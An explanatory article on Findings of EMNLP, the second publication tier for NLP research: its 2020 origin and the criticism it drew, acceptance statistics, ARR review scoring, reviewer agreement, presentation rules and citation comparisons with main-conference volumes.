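# Findings of EMNLP as a second publication tier for language-model research

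## What Findings of EMNLP is and why it was created

Findings of EMNLP is a series of peer-reviewed volumes of research on processing language by computer. Every paper in it was submitted to EMNLP, the Conference on Empirical Methods in Natural Language Processing, whose organisers judged it sound enough to publish but did not select it for the main conference. The first volume came out with the November 2020 conference. The Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL), the field's learned society, publishes the series. Its yearly conference, also called ACL, has its own Findings volumes.

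EMNLP is one of the leading conferences in natural language processing (NLP), the field to which language models belong. It started as a workshop with 14 papers. Its thirtieth edition, held in Suzhou in 2025, received more than 8,000 submissions and accepted over 3,000, according to the general chair's welcome message on the event's online platform (Underline, *EMNLP 2025*, 2025). EMNLP's *Call for Main Conference Papers* for 2026 invites negative results, surveys, new datasets, position papers and attempts to reproduce earlier work, alongside the usual research results.

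### Why a conference place matters, and who awards it

NLP researchers publish much of their best work at conferences, so acceptance at a selective one helps a career in roughly the same way as publishing in a well-known journal does in other sciences. *How Can We Improve Peer Review in NLP?*, an essay in the online AI magazine The Gradient, explains that most people on hiring and grant committees are not experts in the field and want a measure of research quality that they can use without reading the papers. The selectivity of top conferences and journals provides one. If conferences simply accepted more papers, they would lose their status, and NLP would compete less well with other fields for money and posts. The essay argues that citation counts cannot replace selectivity because the standing of authors and their institutions influences them too heavily.

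EMNLP 2020 received 3,677 submissions, 26% more than the year before, and the program chairs, who select the papers, kept the acceptance rate near its usual level, according to their preface to the main proceedings, *2020 Conference on Empirical Methods in Natural Language Processing* (2020). At a steady acceptance rate, the conference grows with the number of submissions, and there are practical limits to how large organisers can make it. *Quality of ACL “Findings”*, an analysis by the Slovak research institute KInIT, notes that the ACL conference published 232 long papers in 2016 and 865 in 2024, and that both ACL and EMNLP have recently hosted more than 3,000 people. According to KInIT, ACL created Findings to meet the demand for publishing space that the conferences could no longer absorb.

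EMNLP selects papers through four levels of reviewers and chairs. Reviewers assess the papers in writing; in 2020 one author of each submission had to be available as a reviewer, with a full load of up to six papers. An area chair leads the reviewers' discussion of a paper and summarizes their assessments in a meta-review. Senior area chairs each oversee a subject track, such as machine translation or question answering, and recommend which of its papers to accept. The program chairs make the final decisions. ACL's *2021Q3 Reports* (2021) counted 3 program chairs, 33 senior area chairs, 196 area chairs and 2,633 primary reviewers for EMNLP 2020. With 3,359 papers under review, that was about 17 papers per area chair and 100 per senior area chair. The senior area chairs and program chairs therefore rely heavily on what the reviewers wrote, which is why the argument over Findings so quickly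 became an argument about reviewers.

### The proposal of April 2020

That year's program chairs, Trevor Cohn, Yulan He and Yang Liu, took up an idea from ACL's reviewing committee and announced it in a post in April 2020. In *EMNLP Findings*, an open letter to the chairs dated 26 April, Yoav Artzi (2020) quoted the post at length before criticising it.

An ordinary conference accepts a paper only if it is good enough to publish and ranks high enough among the submissions to get one of a limited number of places. A rejection does not show others which of these requirements the paper failed. The chairs assumed that a significant number of rejected papers had met the first requirement and failed only the second, and they proposed to judge the two separately.

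For the first they borrowed criteria from PLoS One, a large open-access journal that asks whether research is sound and leaves its importance for readers to judge. Reviewers would have to agree that a paper was well written, made an original contribution, used sound methods and included appropriate analysis and conclusions. The chairs dropped any requirement of high perceived impact. They expected this to open the door to solid work on unfashionable or niche subjects. (Something of the split persists in current review forms, on which reviewers score soundness and excitement separately.)

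The post then named four kinds of paper that would suit Findings better than the main conference:

1. papers that contribute something specific to a narrow subfield and will matter to a small community, though few others will take an interest;
2. papers that improve on the best existing results for one particular task but offer few insights of wider use;
3. papers with new, well-executed experiments and thorough analysis, whose methods reviewers do not find "novel" enough;
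4. papers that do not quite fit EMNLP but may interest particular sub-communities.

This list drew most of the criticism. After some early discussion, and before Artzi wrote, the chairs explained in an addendum that many papers of these kinds would still make fine additions to the main conference, and that Findings would take borderline papers that would otherwise have been rejected. The chairs would choose the main conference papers first, then consider the rest for Findings. They also planned to add some questions to the review form and to tell reviewers not to use the new category as a reason to mark down work they thought untrendy.

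### Artzi's objections

Artzi, a researcher at Cornell, supported the aim. He had paid little attention to the announcement until students came to him worried about what it meant for their choice of topics. They wondered how reviewers would now treat the kind of niche papers that had been getting into EMNLP.

In his letter, he accepted the second and third kinds of paper on the list, which both describe solid work that fails to excite reviewers. He thought the first and fourth, which concern narrowness and fit, would do harm. A topic that looks narrow today may become a field of its own, but if a top conference announces that narrow work belongs elsewhere, researchers who need first-tier publications will stop doing it. The harm would also spread beyond EMNLP, because several conferences serve the same community, and a paper said not to fit one will seem not to fit the rest.

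Sebastian Ruder, an NLP researcher with a widely read newsletter, agreed. In *Reviewing, Taking stock, Theme papers, Poisoning and stealing models, Multimodal generation*, he wrote that papers with an outsized effect on a narrow subfield are exactly what a main conference should showcase. His example was language modelling, which was once a narrow subfield itself. Without its advances, he pointed out, NLP would still be relying on word embeddings alone, which represent single words as lists of numbers. The example is good but chosen with hindsight, since most narrow subfields do not become as influential as language modelling, and reviewers cannot tell in advance which will.

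The addendum's rule that main-conference decisions come first stops the program chairs from steering a niche paper into Findings when it deserves better. It doesn't prevent bias among reviewers, who write their assessments months earlier and may by then have read the list. A reviewer who has come to believe that narrow papers go to Findings may score such a paper a little lower without mentioning narrowness, and the chairs, relying on the scores in good faith, would then rank it lower. Artzi thought that guidelines could not prevent this because busy reviewers read them badly. He gave the example of EMNLP's rules on anonymity and preprints, where complaints about breaches kept turning up in reviews although the program chairs were supposed to handle them centrally. Unlike those complaints, which are easy to spot, a bias against narrow topics would be very hard to separate from the rest of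 a review.

The organisers were sending reviewers two messages that spring. Ruder also described a post on the EMNLP blog that listed poor reasons for rejecting a paper, including a narrow topic. In the preface to the EMNLP proceedings, the chairs later reported some success with their review guidelines, describing many cases in which authors used them to challenge a review, area chairs stepped in and reviewers revised what they had written. This suggests that some people do read guidelines, but it is the chairs' own impression, without a comparison to earlier years. It also concerns faults that authors could see and point to, whereas Artzi was worried about ones they could not.

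He proposed instead to leave the review forms and instructions unchanged. Roughly the top quarter of submissions would enter the main conference as before. Roughly the next quarter would form what he called the "second tier", and valid papers in it that had not excited their reviewers would be offered publication in Findings. Area chairs and senior area chairs would record this choice in an extra column, "Findings if not accepted", in the tables they send to the program chairs. They could consult reviewers about it, but only after they had agreed on a recommendation for the main conference. Reviewers would not need to consider narrowness or fit.

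This would keep the new category from influencing the old decision, and the chairs would apparently have lost only the answers to a few extra questions. Artzi's tiers were bands in a ranking of submissions, whereas the chairs' proposal describes papers of a certain character, some of which might rank quite high. The two descriptions lead to different expectations of what a Findings volume contains.

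Artzi also asked why anyone needed another outlet when workshops and less selective conferences already published sound papers that EMNLP had turned down. He suspected that the reason was largely psychological. Authors tend to send a rejected paper to the next top conference, where new reviewers have to read it, but some might prefer to publish at once under EMNLP's name and move on to their next project. Findings would then save reviewing work, though how much depended on how many submissions had already been rejected elsewhere, and Artzi asked whether anyone knew that number.

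The EMNLP 2020 chairs let authors attach the reviews from an earlier rejection, together with a response to them. According to the EMNLP preface, 349 submissions did so, nearly a tenth of the total. The true share of resubmitted papers was presumably higher, since the option was voluntary and many authors would rather not disclose a rejection.

The last dispute was over the word "journal", which the original post used for Findings and the chairs admitted they had chosen for want of a better term. Artzi objected that some universities promote staff on journal articles and give conference papers less weight or none. NLP has real journals, *Transactions of the ACL* and *Computational Linguistics*, with a journal review process that Findings would not share. Using the term loosely could make evaluators doubt those journals too. The wording did change. That November, Paper Digest's *EMNLP 2020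 (Findings Track) Highlights* (2020) carried a description of Findings as a "sister publication" and an online companion to the conference.

### The first volume and the numbers since

According to the EMNLP (2020) homepage, the submission deadline was 3 June 2020 and authors learned the outcome on 14 September. The preface to the first volume, ACL's *Findings of the Association for Computational Linguistics* (2020), describes its papers as "strong work, worthy of publication" that the main conference had not selected, and expresses the hope that the series will become a home for widely read and highly cited papers. Findings papers had no automatic place on the conference programme, but the organisers set up a process for matching them to workshops where their authors might present them.

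Of the 3,677 submissions that year, 3,359 went out for review; the rest were withdrawn or broke rules on formatting, anonymity or double submission. The main conference accepted 752 of the reviewed papers, or 22.4%, including about 25% of long papers and 17% of short ones. According to The Gradient, Findings accepted roughly another 15%, which would be about 500 papers, or around one in five of those the main conference had rejected. The essay calls this a "soft acceptance rate increase". More than a third of reviewed papers could now be published in one venue or the other, while the acceptance rate that committees look at did not change.

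Later figures come from several places and do not all count the same thing.

| Year | Submissions counted | Main conference | Findings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 3,359 papers sent out for review | 752 (22.4%) | roughly 15% |
| 2024 | 6,395, a third-party total | 1,271 (about 20%) | 1,029 (about 16%) |
| 2025 | 8,174 submissions to the shared review system | 1,811 (22.16%) | 1,418 (17.35%) |

The 2024 acceptance figures are from EMNLP's *Conference Overview*. The submission total is from Paper Copilot's *EMNLP statistics*, which includes industry-track papers and software demonstrations among its acceptances. If the submission total also includes them, the percentages in the table are slightly too low.

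The 2025 row is harder to interpret because EMNLP now takes submissions through ACL Rolling Review (ARR), a shared system in which authors get reviews first and then "commit" the reviewed paper to a particular conference. OpenAccept's *Conference on Empirical Methods in Natural Language Processing (EMNLP)*, an independent tally, notes that the 8,174 are submissions to ARR, not commitments to EMNLP. Authors may never commit papers that get poor reviews, so the acceptance rates for committed papers were probably higher than 22% and 17%. The main-conference rates for 2020 and 2025 are therefore similar partly because submissions were counted differently.

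The *Findings of the Association for Computational Linguistics* index page in ACL's online archive lists 549 papers in the EMNLP volume for 2022, 1,060 for 2023, 1,004 for 2024 and 1,406 for 2025. The 2024 and 2025 counts are slightly lower than the acceptances in the table, probably because a few authors withdrew their papers.

The nearest comparison for 2026 is EMNLP's sister conference, ACL, which reported 12,148 submissions, with 2,296 papers in the main conference and 2,163 in Findings (ACL, 2026). Japan's National Institute of Informatics (NII, 2026) gives the acceptance rates as 18.9% and 17.8%. The two groups were almost equal in size, whereas EMNLP 2020 had about three main-conference papers for every two in Findings.

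The pressure that led to Findings has since grown. ACL Rolling Review's *An explanatory letter on the ARR May 2026 cycle* (2026) reports 17,087 submissions for that cycle, up from 10,518 in January, while the number of qualified area chairs rose only from 1,415 to 1,424. Authors can commit these papers to any conference that uses the system, so the total does not show how many went to EMNLP. The letter also says that ACL's leadership was, for the first time in the society's history, considering limits on submissions.

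## How papers are sorted between the main conference and Findings

Authors need not apply to Findings separately. In ACL's *Main Conference* call, the ACL 2026 organisers promised to consider papers for Findings automatically if they missed the main conference. In ACL's *The 2025 Conference on Empirical Methods in Natural Language Processing* (2025), the EMNLP program chairs describe the papers in Findings as "the next" 17% after the main conference. This suggests that Findings is a lower band in a single ranking, as Artzi pictured it in 2020, whereas ARR's instructions to reviewers describe it more as a kind of paper. Both descriptions are partly right because reviewers and area chairs apply the instructions, and senior area chairs then have to rank the papers.

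### One paper's route through EMNLP 2026

Authors submit their papers to ARR by 25 May 2026. Three reviewers, who do not know who wrote the paper, each give it scores for soundness, excitement and overall assessment, from 1 to 5 in half-point steps. The authors can reply from 7 to 13 July, and the reviewers can change their scores.

Reviewers use the overall assessment score to recommend a paper for the main conference or Findings. *From peer review nuances to best practices* (Lu, 2026) reproduces the scale. A 4 means that the paper could go into a conference, a 3 that it could go into Findings, and a 2 that it needs substantial revisions first. A 3.5 means "Borderline Conference", a 2.5 means "Borderline Findings", and a 5 is for possible award winners. According to a note above the scale, the main criteria for Findings are soundness and reproducibility, while reviewers may also consider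 novelty, impact and other factors when recommending a paper for the conference. EMNLP based its 2026 decisions on ARR's reviews and meta-reviews, so this scale applied there.

Suppose a dataset paper gets overall scores of 3, 3 and 3.5, with high marks for soundness and middling ones for excitement. The area chair writes a meta-review and adds a score on the same scale. Under ACL Rolling Review's *ARR Area Chair Guidelines* (2024), area chairs need not average the reviewers' scores, though they should mostly follow the reviewers on soundness when the reviewers agree. Among good papers, the main conference then takes those that stand out in some respect and have no other problems, so a paper may be placed in Findings even if it has nothing left to fix.

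Area chairs also don't decide on reviewers' excitement alone. They may recommend an exciting paper for Findings because something else counts against it, or a less exciting one for the main conference. One of ARR's examples is a high-quality resource for a language that has none of that type, which may not sound novel but could matter a great deal to the people who need it. The guidelines allow an area chair to give such a resource either a 3 or a 4.

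Authors receive the meta-review on 30 July and have until 2 August to commit the paper to EMNLP. They can instead revise it and resubmit it to ARR. For committed papers, senior area chairs make recommendations and the program chairs decide, with results due on 20 August. A score of 4 from the area chair does not guarantee acceptance, because each conference sets its own criteria for choosing among papers that ARR has reviewed.

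At EMNLP 2025, 168 senior area chairs handled 4,512 committed papers, about 27 each. Some 40% of these papers entered the main conference and 31% entered Findings. The official rates are much lower because they also count papers that were never committed. At ACL 2026, 35% of the 6,564 committed papers entered the main conference and 33% entered Findings, calculated from figures in ACL's *The 64th Annual Meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics* (2026). Main conference, Findings and rejection were therefore almost equally common outcomes for papers committed to ACL 2026.

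Papers submitted from October 2026 must first be accepted for review. Under the *ACL sustainable reviewing policy* (2026), ACL Rolling Review takes only as many papers as its reviewers can handle. A paper is guaranteed a review only if its authors name a qualified reviewer or chair who will serve in that cycle and vouch for the paper. Other submissions enter a lottery for the remaining places.

### Ranking papers under a quota

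Area chairs make recommendations without regard to how many papers the conference can take, but senior area chairs must work within quotas. *Program Chairs' Report on Peer Review at ACL 2023* (Rogers, Karpinska et al., 2023) explains how the quotas worked at ACL, EMNLP's sister conference. EMNLP has published no comparable analysis, so most of the statistics below are from ACL.

The senior area chairs at ACL 2023 weighed the meta-reviews, their own editorial priorities and a quota of about 22% for the main conference and 35% for Findings. The 35% must include main-conference papers, because Findings took about 18% of direct submissions (those that did not come through ARR), which the program chairs describe as more than they had planned. Senior area chairs who ran out of places could rank further papers as "maybes", and the program chairs fitted in as many of these as they could.

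Antonios Anastasopoulos first did this work at EMNLP 2023, where he and his colleagues ranked the papers in one large track. He describes the process in *The Impossible Task of Conference SACs/PCs*, posted under the username antonisa. They sorted papers into five classes: accept to main, borderline between main and Findings, accept to Findings, borderline between Findings and rejection, and reject. They divided the papers at random for a first classification, then discussed every paper together in meetings that lasted several hours and gave each borderline paper a priority from 1 to 5.

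They sorted a spreadsheet by score to find papers that seemed out of place, such as one with high soundness scores among the rejections. They then went back to the reviews and the paper itself, and either moved the paper up or confirmed their first decision. When a paper with low scores was among the acceptances, it was often because the area chair had chosen to ignore a bad review. The process took more than five full working days and was unpaid.

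Papers that nearly everyone liked or disliked were easy to place, but most fell in between. Anastasopoulos estimates that even a 50% acceptance rate would have left out decent papers. That rate combines main-conference and Findings acceptances, so on his account Findings was also rejecting work worth publishing. His estimate is one person's impression of one track, and it includes papers with flaws that their authors could easily have fixed. His group paid little attention to the target rate when making recommendations and asked the program chairs, who had the final say, for a larger quota.

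The chairs of ACL 2023 hoped that every sound paper would be accepted at least to Findings. But about 22% of the rejected papers received a soundness score of 3 or more from all three reviewers, meaning that the reviewers found enough support for the main claims. The same was true of 65% of Findings papers and 88% of main-conference papers. Some of the rejected papers may have had faults that the scores did not capture, but a quota would produce the same pattern even if none of them did.

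Decisions on close cases can also depend on factors other than the reviews. The ACL 2026 program chairs wanted a balanced program, and ACL Rolling Review tells authors that borderline papers get priority if nobody has posted a version with the authors' names on it.

According to ACL's *2025Q3 Reports* (2025), authors were surprised when papers with high meta-review scores were accepted to neither the main conference nor Findings. ACL's peer review committee was considering a plan for ARR, rather than the conferences, to decide which papers enter Findings, so that a high score would guarantee at least a Findings place. This would reverse the order used in 2020, when the chairs chose the main conference papers first. EMNLP 2026 still made all its own final decisions.

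### What reviewers have had to score

ACL 2023 replaced the traditional overall recommendation with separate scores for soundness and excitement. In their explanation to authors, the organisers noted frequent complaints that reviewers rejected solid work as unsurprising or too niche. They argued that a single score inevitably mixes such tastes with judgements of quality. With two scores, chairs could recognise a paper that was sound but had not excited its reviewers, and accept it somewhere. Authors could focus their replies on soundness, where an argument might change a reviewer's mind.

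On ACL's 2023 review form, a soundness score of 3 meant that a study sufficiently supported its major claims, though minor points might need more work. A 2 meant that some main claims lacked support or that there were major technical problems. The excitement score was explicitly a personal judgment. A 4.5 meant that the reviewer would fight for the paper. A 3.5, which comes close to defining a Findings paper, meant that the reviewer thought the paper deserved acceptance but that it would not be a big loss if people did not see it at the conference.

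EMNLP 2023 kept the two scores. In February 2025 ARR restored an overall score alongside them, this time with outcomes such as Findings marked on the scale. Area chairs can still see the two scores separately, but reviewers again make the combined judgement that the ACL 2023 chairs had wanted to split. Reviewers now also judge whether a paper belongs in Findings, which makes Artzi's warning about reviewer bias more relevant than it was in 2020.

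Lu found that 29.7% of 3,006 reviews from EMNLP 2025 had a different overall score after the authors' reply. Most of the changes (24.2% of all reviews) were of half a point, and about two-thirds of those were between 2.5 and 3 or between 3 and 3.5. So about one review in six moved to or from 3, the Findings score, no doubt partly because so many papers score near the middle.

### How much the scores count

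Rogers and colleagues used a regression to estimate how the 2023 scores related to the final decisions. For Findings, the model has this form:

log(odds of Findings over rejection) = constant + 0.71 × mean soundness + 0.61 × mean excitement + terms for the chairs' recommendations

Each additional point of mean soundness adds 0.71 to the log-odds, which multiplies the odds by 2.03. A matching equation covers the main conference. The ranges in the table come from the standard errors.

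| One more point of | Outcome, against rejection | Coefficient (standard error) | Odds multiplied by | Approximate 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean soundness | Findings | 0.71 (0.22) | 2.03 | 1.3 to 3.1 |
| Mean soundness | Main conference | 0.76 (0.37) | 2.14 | 1.0 to 4.4 |
| Mean excitement | Findings | 0.61 (0.23) | 1.84 | 1.2 to 2.9 |
| Mean excitement | Main conference | 0.03 (0.42) | 1.03 | 0.5 to 2.3 |

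If a paper is equally likely to be accepted to Findings or rejected, one more point for soundness from each of its three reviewers would raise the odds of Findings to about 2 to 1. Its chance of Findings, out of those two outcomes, would rise from 50% to 67%. One more point from only one reviewer would raise the mean soundness score by a third of a point and the chance to about 56%.

In the last row, an extra point for excitement hardly changed a paper's odds of reaching the main conference, which is odd because excitement was supposed to separate the main conference from Findings. Taken literally, the table even implies that exciting papers were more likely to land in Findings than in the main conference.

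The main reason is that the regression compares papers with the same recommendations from their area chairs and senior area chairs, who had seen the scores before making those recommendations. If a high excitement score persuades a senior area chair to recommend the main conference, the regression attributes that effect to the recommendation and only any remaining influence to excitement. It therefore understates the total influence of both scores. Very little influence remained for the main conference, where the senior area chairs' recommendations predicted the outcome almost perfectly. Soundness and excitement were also correlated at 0.68, which makes their effects hard to separate, and the standard error of 0.42 is large enough to allow for a doubling or a halving of the odds.

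The link between excitement and the main conference is easy to see without the model. All three reviewers gave a positive excitement score (3.5 or more) to 48% of main-conference papers, 11% of Findings papers and 3% of rejected papers. But unanimous excitement was not strictly required, since about 12% of main-conference papers had excited only one reviewer.

### How far reviewers agree

Krippendorff's alpha measures how much reviewers of the same paper agree. It equals 1 minus the ratio of their actual disagreement to the disagreement expected if all the scores were shuffled among the papers, so perfect agreement gives 1 and chance-level agreement gives 0. For 3,847 papers at ACL 2023, alpha was about 0.32 for soundness and 0.31 for excitement, below the 0.6 usually considered "substantial" agreement. Alpha was also about 0.32 at EMNLP 2022, which still used a single recommendation, so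 splitting the score did not make reviewers more consistent.

Rogers and colleagues see more agreement among reviewers on soundness than on excitement. When they reduced the scores to yes or no, reviewers of accepted papers agreed on soundness 77% of the time and on excitement 37%. But nearly all of these reviewers call the papers sound, so they would often agree by chance. Alpha, which corrects for chance agreement, was 0.03 for soundness and 0.09 for excitement on the same yes-or-no scores.

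Reviewer agreement on accepted papers matters most for the line between Findings and the main conference, because chairs have to choose within that group. On the full scales, agreement (alpha) among these papers was only 0.09 for soundness and 0.12 for excitement. Some fall was inevitable, since leaving out the rejected papers removes many of the clearest differences. By a rough calculation that treats alpha as the correlation between two reviewers' scores, the average excitement scores of two separate panels of three would correlate at about 0.58 across all papers, but only 0.29 across accepted ones. Two papers near the line could easily change places with different reviewers, which is a good reason for senior area chairs to read the reviews and not just sort by score.

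### Whether niche work ends up in Findings

If reviewers or chairs were diverting niche work into Findings, tracks for that work should have more Findings papers and fewer main conference papers than usual. The ACL 2023 figures for direct submissions allow a rough check.

| Track | Submissions | Main conference | Findings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linguistic Diversity | 18 | 27.78% | 22.22% |
| Ethics and NLP | 54 | 22.22% | 31.48% |
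| Multilingualism and Cross-Lingual NLP | 85 | 20.00% | 30.59% |
| Sentiment Analysis, Stylistic Analysis, Argument Mining | 107 | 17.76% | 30.84% |
| Interpretability and Analysis of Models | 189 | 24.34% | 28.04% |
| Large Language Models | 252 | 28.17% | 21.03% |
| All direct submissions | 4,559 | 20.73% | 18.36% |

The 26 tracks add up to only 3,693 submissions, probably because the overall total also includes withdrawn papers and those the chairs handled separately because of conflicts of interest. Within the tracks, about 23.8% of submissions were accepted to the main conference and 21.6% to Findings, and these rates are a fairer baseline for any single track.

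Ethics, Multilingualism and Interpretability together had 96 Findings papers and 75 main-conference papers, where average rates would have given 71 and 78. Most of the extra Findings papers therefore correspond to fewer rejections, not to a clearly lower main-conference rate. The numbers are small, and one more main-conference paper would have raised the Ethics rate by almost two percentage points. Interpretability, with 189 submissions, was also hardly niche. Sentiment Analysis, one of the field's oldest and most popular subjects, fits the pattern of diversion to Findings better than any of the three. Linguistic Diversity was tiny, but 5 of its 18 papers got into the main conference.

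The quotas limit what comparing track totals can reveal. Senior area chairs worked towards similar targets, which partly protected small fields from losing places to fashionable ones, although main-conference rates still ranged from 15% to 29%. Any bias against narrow topics would therefore appear mainly in which papers were chosen within each track, and track totals don't show that.

The acceptance rate was 66.25% for reproduction studies, 56.85% for theory and 49.79% for work on low-resource settings, compared with an average of 46.92% for reviewed papers. These rates combine the main conference and Findings, so they don't show how the chairs divided accepted papers between the two. For example, the rate for reproduction studies would be the same if the chairs had sent all the accepted ones to Findings.

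Reviewers' tastes could affect how papers are sorted. In an earlier survey that Rogers and colleagues cite, 54% of reviewers reported receiving papers that were in the right area but on subjects that did not interest them. ACL Rolling Review lists "the topic is too niche" among the poor grounds for criticising a paper, and in May 2026 it offered reviewers an optional tool, REVAS, that can flag such comments in a draft review. REVAS checks only written comments, so it would miss the unspoken bias that Artzi feared.

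## What a Findings acceptance is worth

A Findings paper appears permanently in the ACL Anthology, the society's free online archive, alongside main-conference papers, and researchers can cite it in the same way. Main-conference papers also get a slot on the programme, which Findings papers were not guaranteed in 2020. Findings authors have since gained more access to the conference, but the rules differ from one ACL conference to another.

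### Presenting the paper

Kushal Arora set up the 2020 scheme that matched Findings papers to workshops, according to the front matter of EMNLP (2020). By 2024 some Findings authors were presenting at the conference itself. According to ACL's *2024 EMNLP Conference Registration* page, an author of each accepted paper had to register it for presentation, unless it was a Findings paper that nobody was presenting. ACL's *2025 EMNLP Conference Registration* page had the same exemption. Presenting cost $200 in person or $100 online, on top of ordinary registration, and the fee covered up to two papers.

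EMNLP 2026 probably also allowed Findings papers to appear in the proceedings without being presented. Its call for papers required authors to present every accepted paper for it to appear there, but didn't mention Findings. Computational Linguistics' *EMNLP 2026* (2026), a notice to the journal's authors, who can also present at the conference, does include the exemption for Findings papers. This is weak evidence by itself, because the journal seems to reuse the text. Its *EACL 2026* notice has the same wording, which was wrong for that conference. But the exemption had applied at the two previous EMNLPs, and ACL kept it for its 2026 conference.

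EACL, the society's European conference, chose differently in March 2026. According to its *Registration Information* page, authors had to present all Findings papers, in person or online, and the organisers would remove unregistered papers from the proceedings. ACL (2026) describes the programme in the front matter to the Findings volume. Of the 355 Findings papers, 203 were presented in Rabat, all as posters, and 152 were presented online. Findings posters outnumbered main-conference posters in their shared sessions, because 195 of the 328 main-conference papers presented in person were talks and only 133 were posters. Online, a 90-minute session held nine Findings papers or six main-conference papers.

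Main-conference authors must present their papers, which gives them an audience but usually means paying for registration. A student presenting one paper online at EACL paid at least $250, plus $50 for membership, unless a subsidy or waiver applied. A Findings paper at EMNLP 2025 required no registration fee if it was not presented, so Findings could be the cheaper way into the archive for a group with little money.

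### Rankings and committees

Some universities and funders judge computer science conferences by the CORE ranking, which grades them A*, A, B and lower. CORE raised EMNLP from A to A* in 2023, but it has no separate grade for Findings, as KInIT points out. Evaluators must therefore decide whether a Findings paper shares EMNLP's grade, deserves a lower one or has none.

Researchers also disagree about what a Findings acceptance is worth. The sceptics KInIT describes point to acceptance rates above 30% and to the poor reputation of other companion volumes. The complaint about reputation is partly a misunderstanding, since those volumes usually contain workshop papers and software demonstrations, while Findings papers went through the main conference's review. KInIT also notes that many funding schemes give little money for conference papers of any kind. Under those schemes, the difference between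 Findings and the main conference presumably matters less.

Rogers and Augenstein (2020), in *What Can We Do to Improve Peer Review in NLP?*, were more pessimistic. They noted that hiring and grant committees rely on low acceptance rates, and predicted that Findings would "always remain a second-tier outlet" in academic rankings, whatever NLP researchers came to think of it. Neither they nor KInIT cite any committee's rules, so these are the impressions of researchers who deal with such committees.

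Authors seem to think a Findings place is worth having. The Findings of EMNLP volumes for 2024 and 2025 contain 98 or 99% of the papers accepted to them, so very few authors can have turned the offer down. But authors knew when they committed their papers to EMNLP that they might be offered Findings, and those who would have refused may not have committed a paper.

### Criticism from inside Findings

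Rogers and Augenstein published their own paper in the first Findings volume. They mainly argue that reviewers cannot rank papers with quite different strengths and weaknesses on one scale, as conferences ask them to. They wrote that Findings did not solve this problem and created new ones. Like Artzi, they expected reviewers to mark down unfashionable work to nudge it towards Findings. Their other objections concern what happens after acceptance.

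If Findings counts for less with committees, and unfashionable papers end up there more often, people who work on unfashionable topics will have worse careers. How much worse depends on what would have happened to their papers otherwise. Findings gives a publication to an author whose paper would have been rejected, but it hurts one whose paper would have entered the main conference if a reviewer hadn't steered it to Findings. The 2020 chairs meant to help the first author, while Rogers and Augenstein were worried about the second. Both effects can occur, and we can't tell which is larger from the number of niche papers in Findings.

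Rogers and Augenstein also thought that Findings would encourage "fast science", because authors could publish a paper as it stood instead of improving it for another conference. This would help authors in the short run, especially if their record-breaking results were about to be overtaken, but would leave the field with more papers that were less well executed. They mention ELMo, an early language model that represented words according to their context. The ELMo paper got low scores from reviewers at the machine-learning conference ICLR, then won an award at NAACL, ACL's North American conference. If ICLR had offered something like Findings, ELMo's authors might have settled for that.

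Earlier publication is valuable in a fast-moving field, and another round of review doesn't reliably make papers better. Rogers and colleagues found no sign that resubmitted papers had an advantage at ACL 2023, even though their authors had received feedback and had time to act on it. The comparison is not entirely fair to resubmissions, because most had already failed once and may have started out weaker. Many also left the pool when another conference accepted them. Still, the result gives little support to the idea that another round of review greatly improves papers.

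Repeat submissions also use up reviewers' time. If all 1,418 Findings papers from EMNLP 2025 had instead gone to another conference with three reviewers per paper, they would have needed about 4,250 more reviews in the first round alone. It is harder to say how many would have been resubmitted. At ACL 2023, authors declared 754 of 4,559 direct submissions (16.5%) to be resubmissions. The program chairs, including Anna Rogers, considered this fairly low and suggested it was possibly because researchers had come to accept Findings as a place to publish.

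They offered this only tentatively and had no figure from before Findings to compare it with. The 16.5% also overstates how many rejected papers were resubmitted. The ACL deadline fell shortly before EACL and ICLR announced their decisions, so the chairs let authors submit papers that were still under review at those conferences. EACL and ICLR account for 399 of the 754.

EMNLP 2020 and ACL 2023 both let authors attach reviews from an earlier submission, which allows a rough comparison. They did so for 9.5% of submissions in 2020 and 5.3% in 2023. The drop is consistent with the chairs' suggestion, but the two figures come from different conferences, and authors may have become less willing to show old reviews. In 2023, only about a third of those who declared a resubmission attached any.

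Rogers and Augenstein describe a 2006 experiment at SIGCOMM, a computer networking conference, that gives another argument for Findings. The organisers settled the easy cases first, then gave the disputed papers up to nine additional reviewers. Having to weigh, for example, one paper's incomplete evaluation against another's narrow usefulness reportedly nearly drove these reviewers insane. If even that much reviewing cannot settle which borderline papers are better, some will always miss the main conference through bad luck. This does less harm when there is a Findings tier, because their authors still get a publication. But Findings also creates a lower boundary, between Findings and rejection, where luck matters just as much.

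"What Can We Do to Improve Peer Review in NLP?" is a good example of a paper that EMNLP 2020 would have rejected if Findings had not existed. Rogers and Augenstein report that its reviewers were disappointed that it proposed nothing new. One of its proposals was to ask reviewers for specific scores instead of an overall recommendation, which is roughly what ACL did in 2023. Rogers was a program chair of that conference and could put her own ideas into practice, so the example is little evidence of how much attention an ordinary Findings paper gets.

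Their last objection, and the hardest to answer, is that Findings makes new conferences less likely. EMNLP began as a venue for papers that conservative ACL reviewers had rejected, and it helped make the field more empirical. They argue that if ACL had created Findings in 1996, EMNLP would probably not exist, because authors who can publish their rejected work under an established name have less reason to found their own conference. Publishing sooner and resubmitting less do not make up for this. The founders of a new conference can choose its reviewers and set its standards, whereas Findings accepts the papers that existing reviewers rank just below the main conference's. But nobody can observe the conferences that Findings may have prevented, and the argument rests on a single historical case.

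### Citations

Researchers at KInIT, who often submit to ACL conferences, wanted more than anecdotal evidence of the quality of Findings. In late July 2024 they collected Google Scholar citation counts for 34,643 papers in 49 proceedings volumes from 2020 to 2023. Nine were Findings volumes: four from EMNLP, three from ACL and one each from NAACL and EACL. They compared only volumes from the same year, so that the papers had had about the same time to gather citations.

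KInIT's main measure was the h-index, the largest number h such that h papers in the volume have at least h citations each. Every Findings volume had a lower h-index than its main conference. The gap was more than 30% for all of them except EMNLP 2023, and reached 40% for some of the earlier volumes. The Findings volumes did about as well as conferences ranked one CORE grade below their main conferences. KInIT concluded that EMNLP and ACL Findings clearly outperformed B-ranked conferences and matched A-ranked ones, but fell short of A*.

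Part of the gap comes from the size of the volumes, since a larger volume has more chances to include well-cited papers. A simple model gives an idea of how much. Suppose that a volume has N papers, and that the number with at least k citations is cN/k, where c is a constant. The h-index is the point at which this number equals k:

cN/h = h, so h = √(cN)

Findings was about two-thirds the size of the main volume at EMNLP 2020. Even if its papers were just as well cited, a volume of that size would have an h-index 18% lower, assuming the number of papers with at least k citations falls as 1/k. If highly cited papers are rarer and the number falls as 1/k², the difference is 13%. On these assumptions, size explains between a third and three-fifths of an h-index gap of 30 to 40%.

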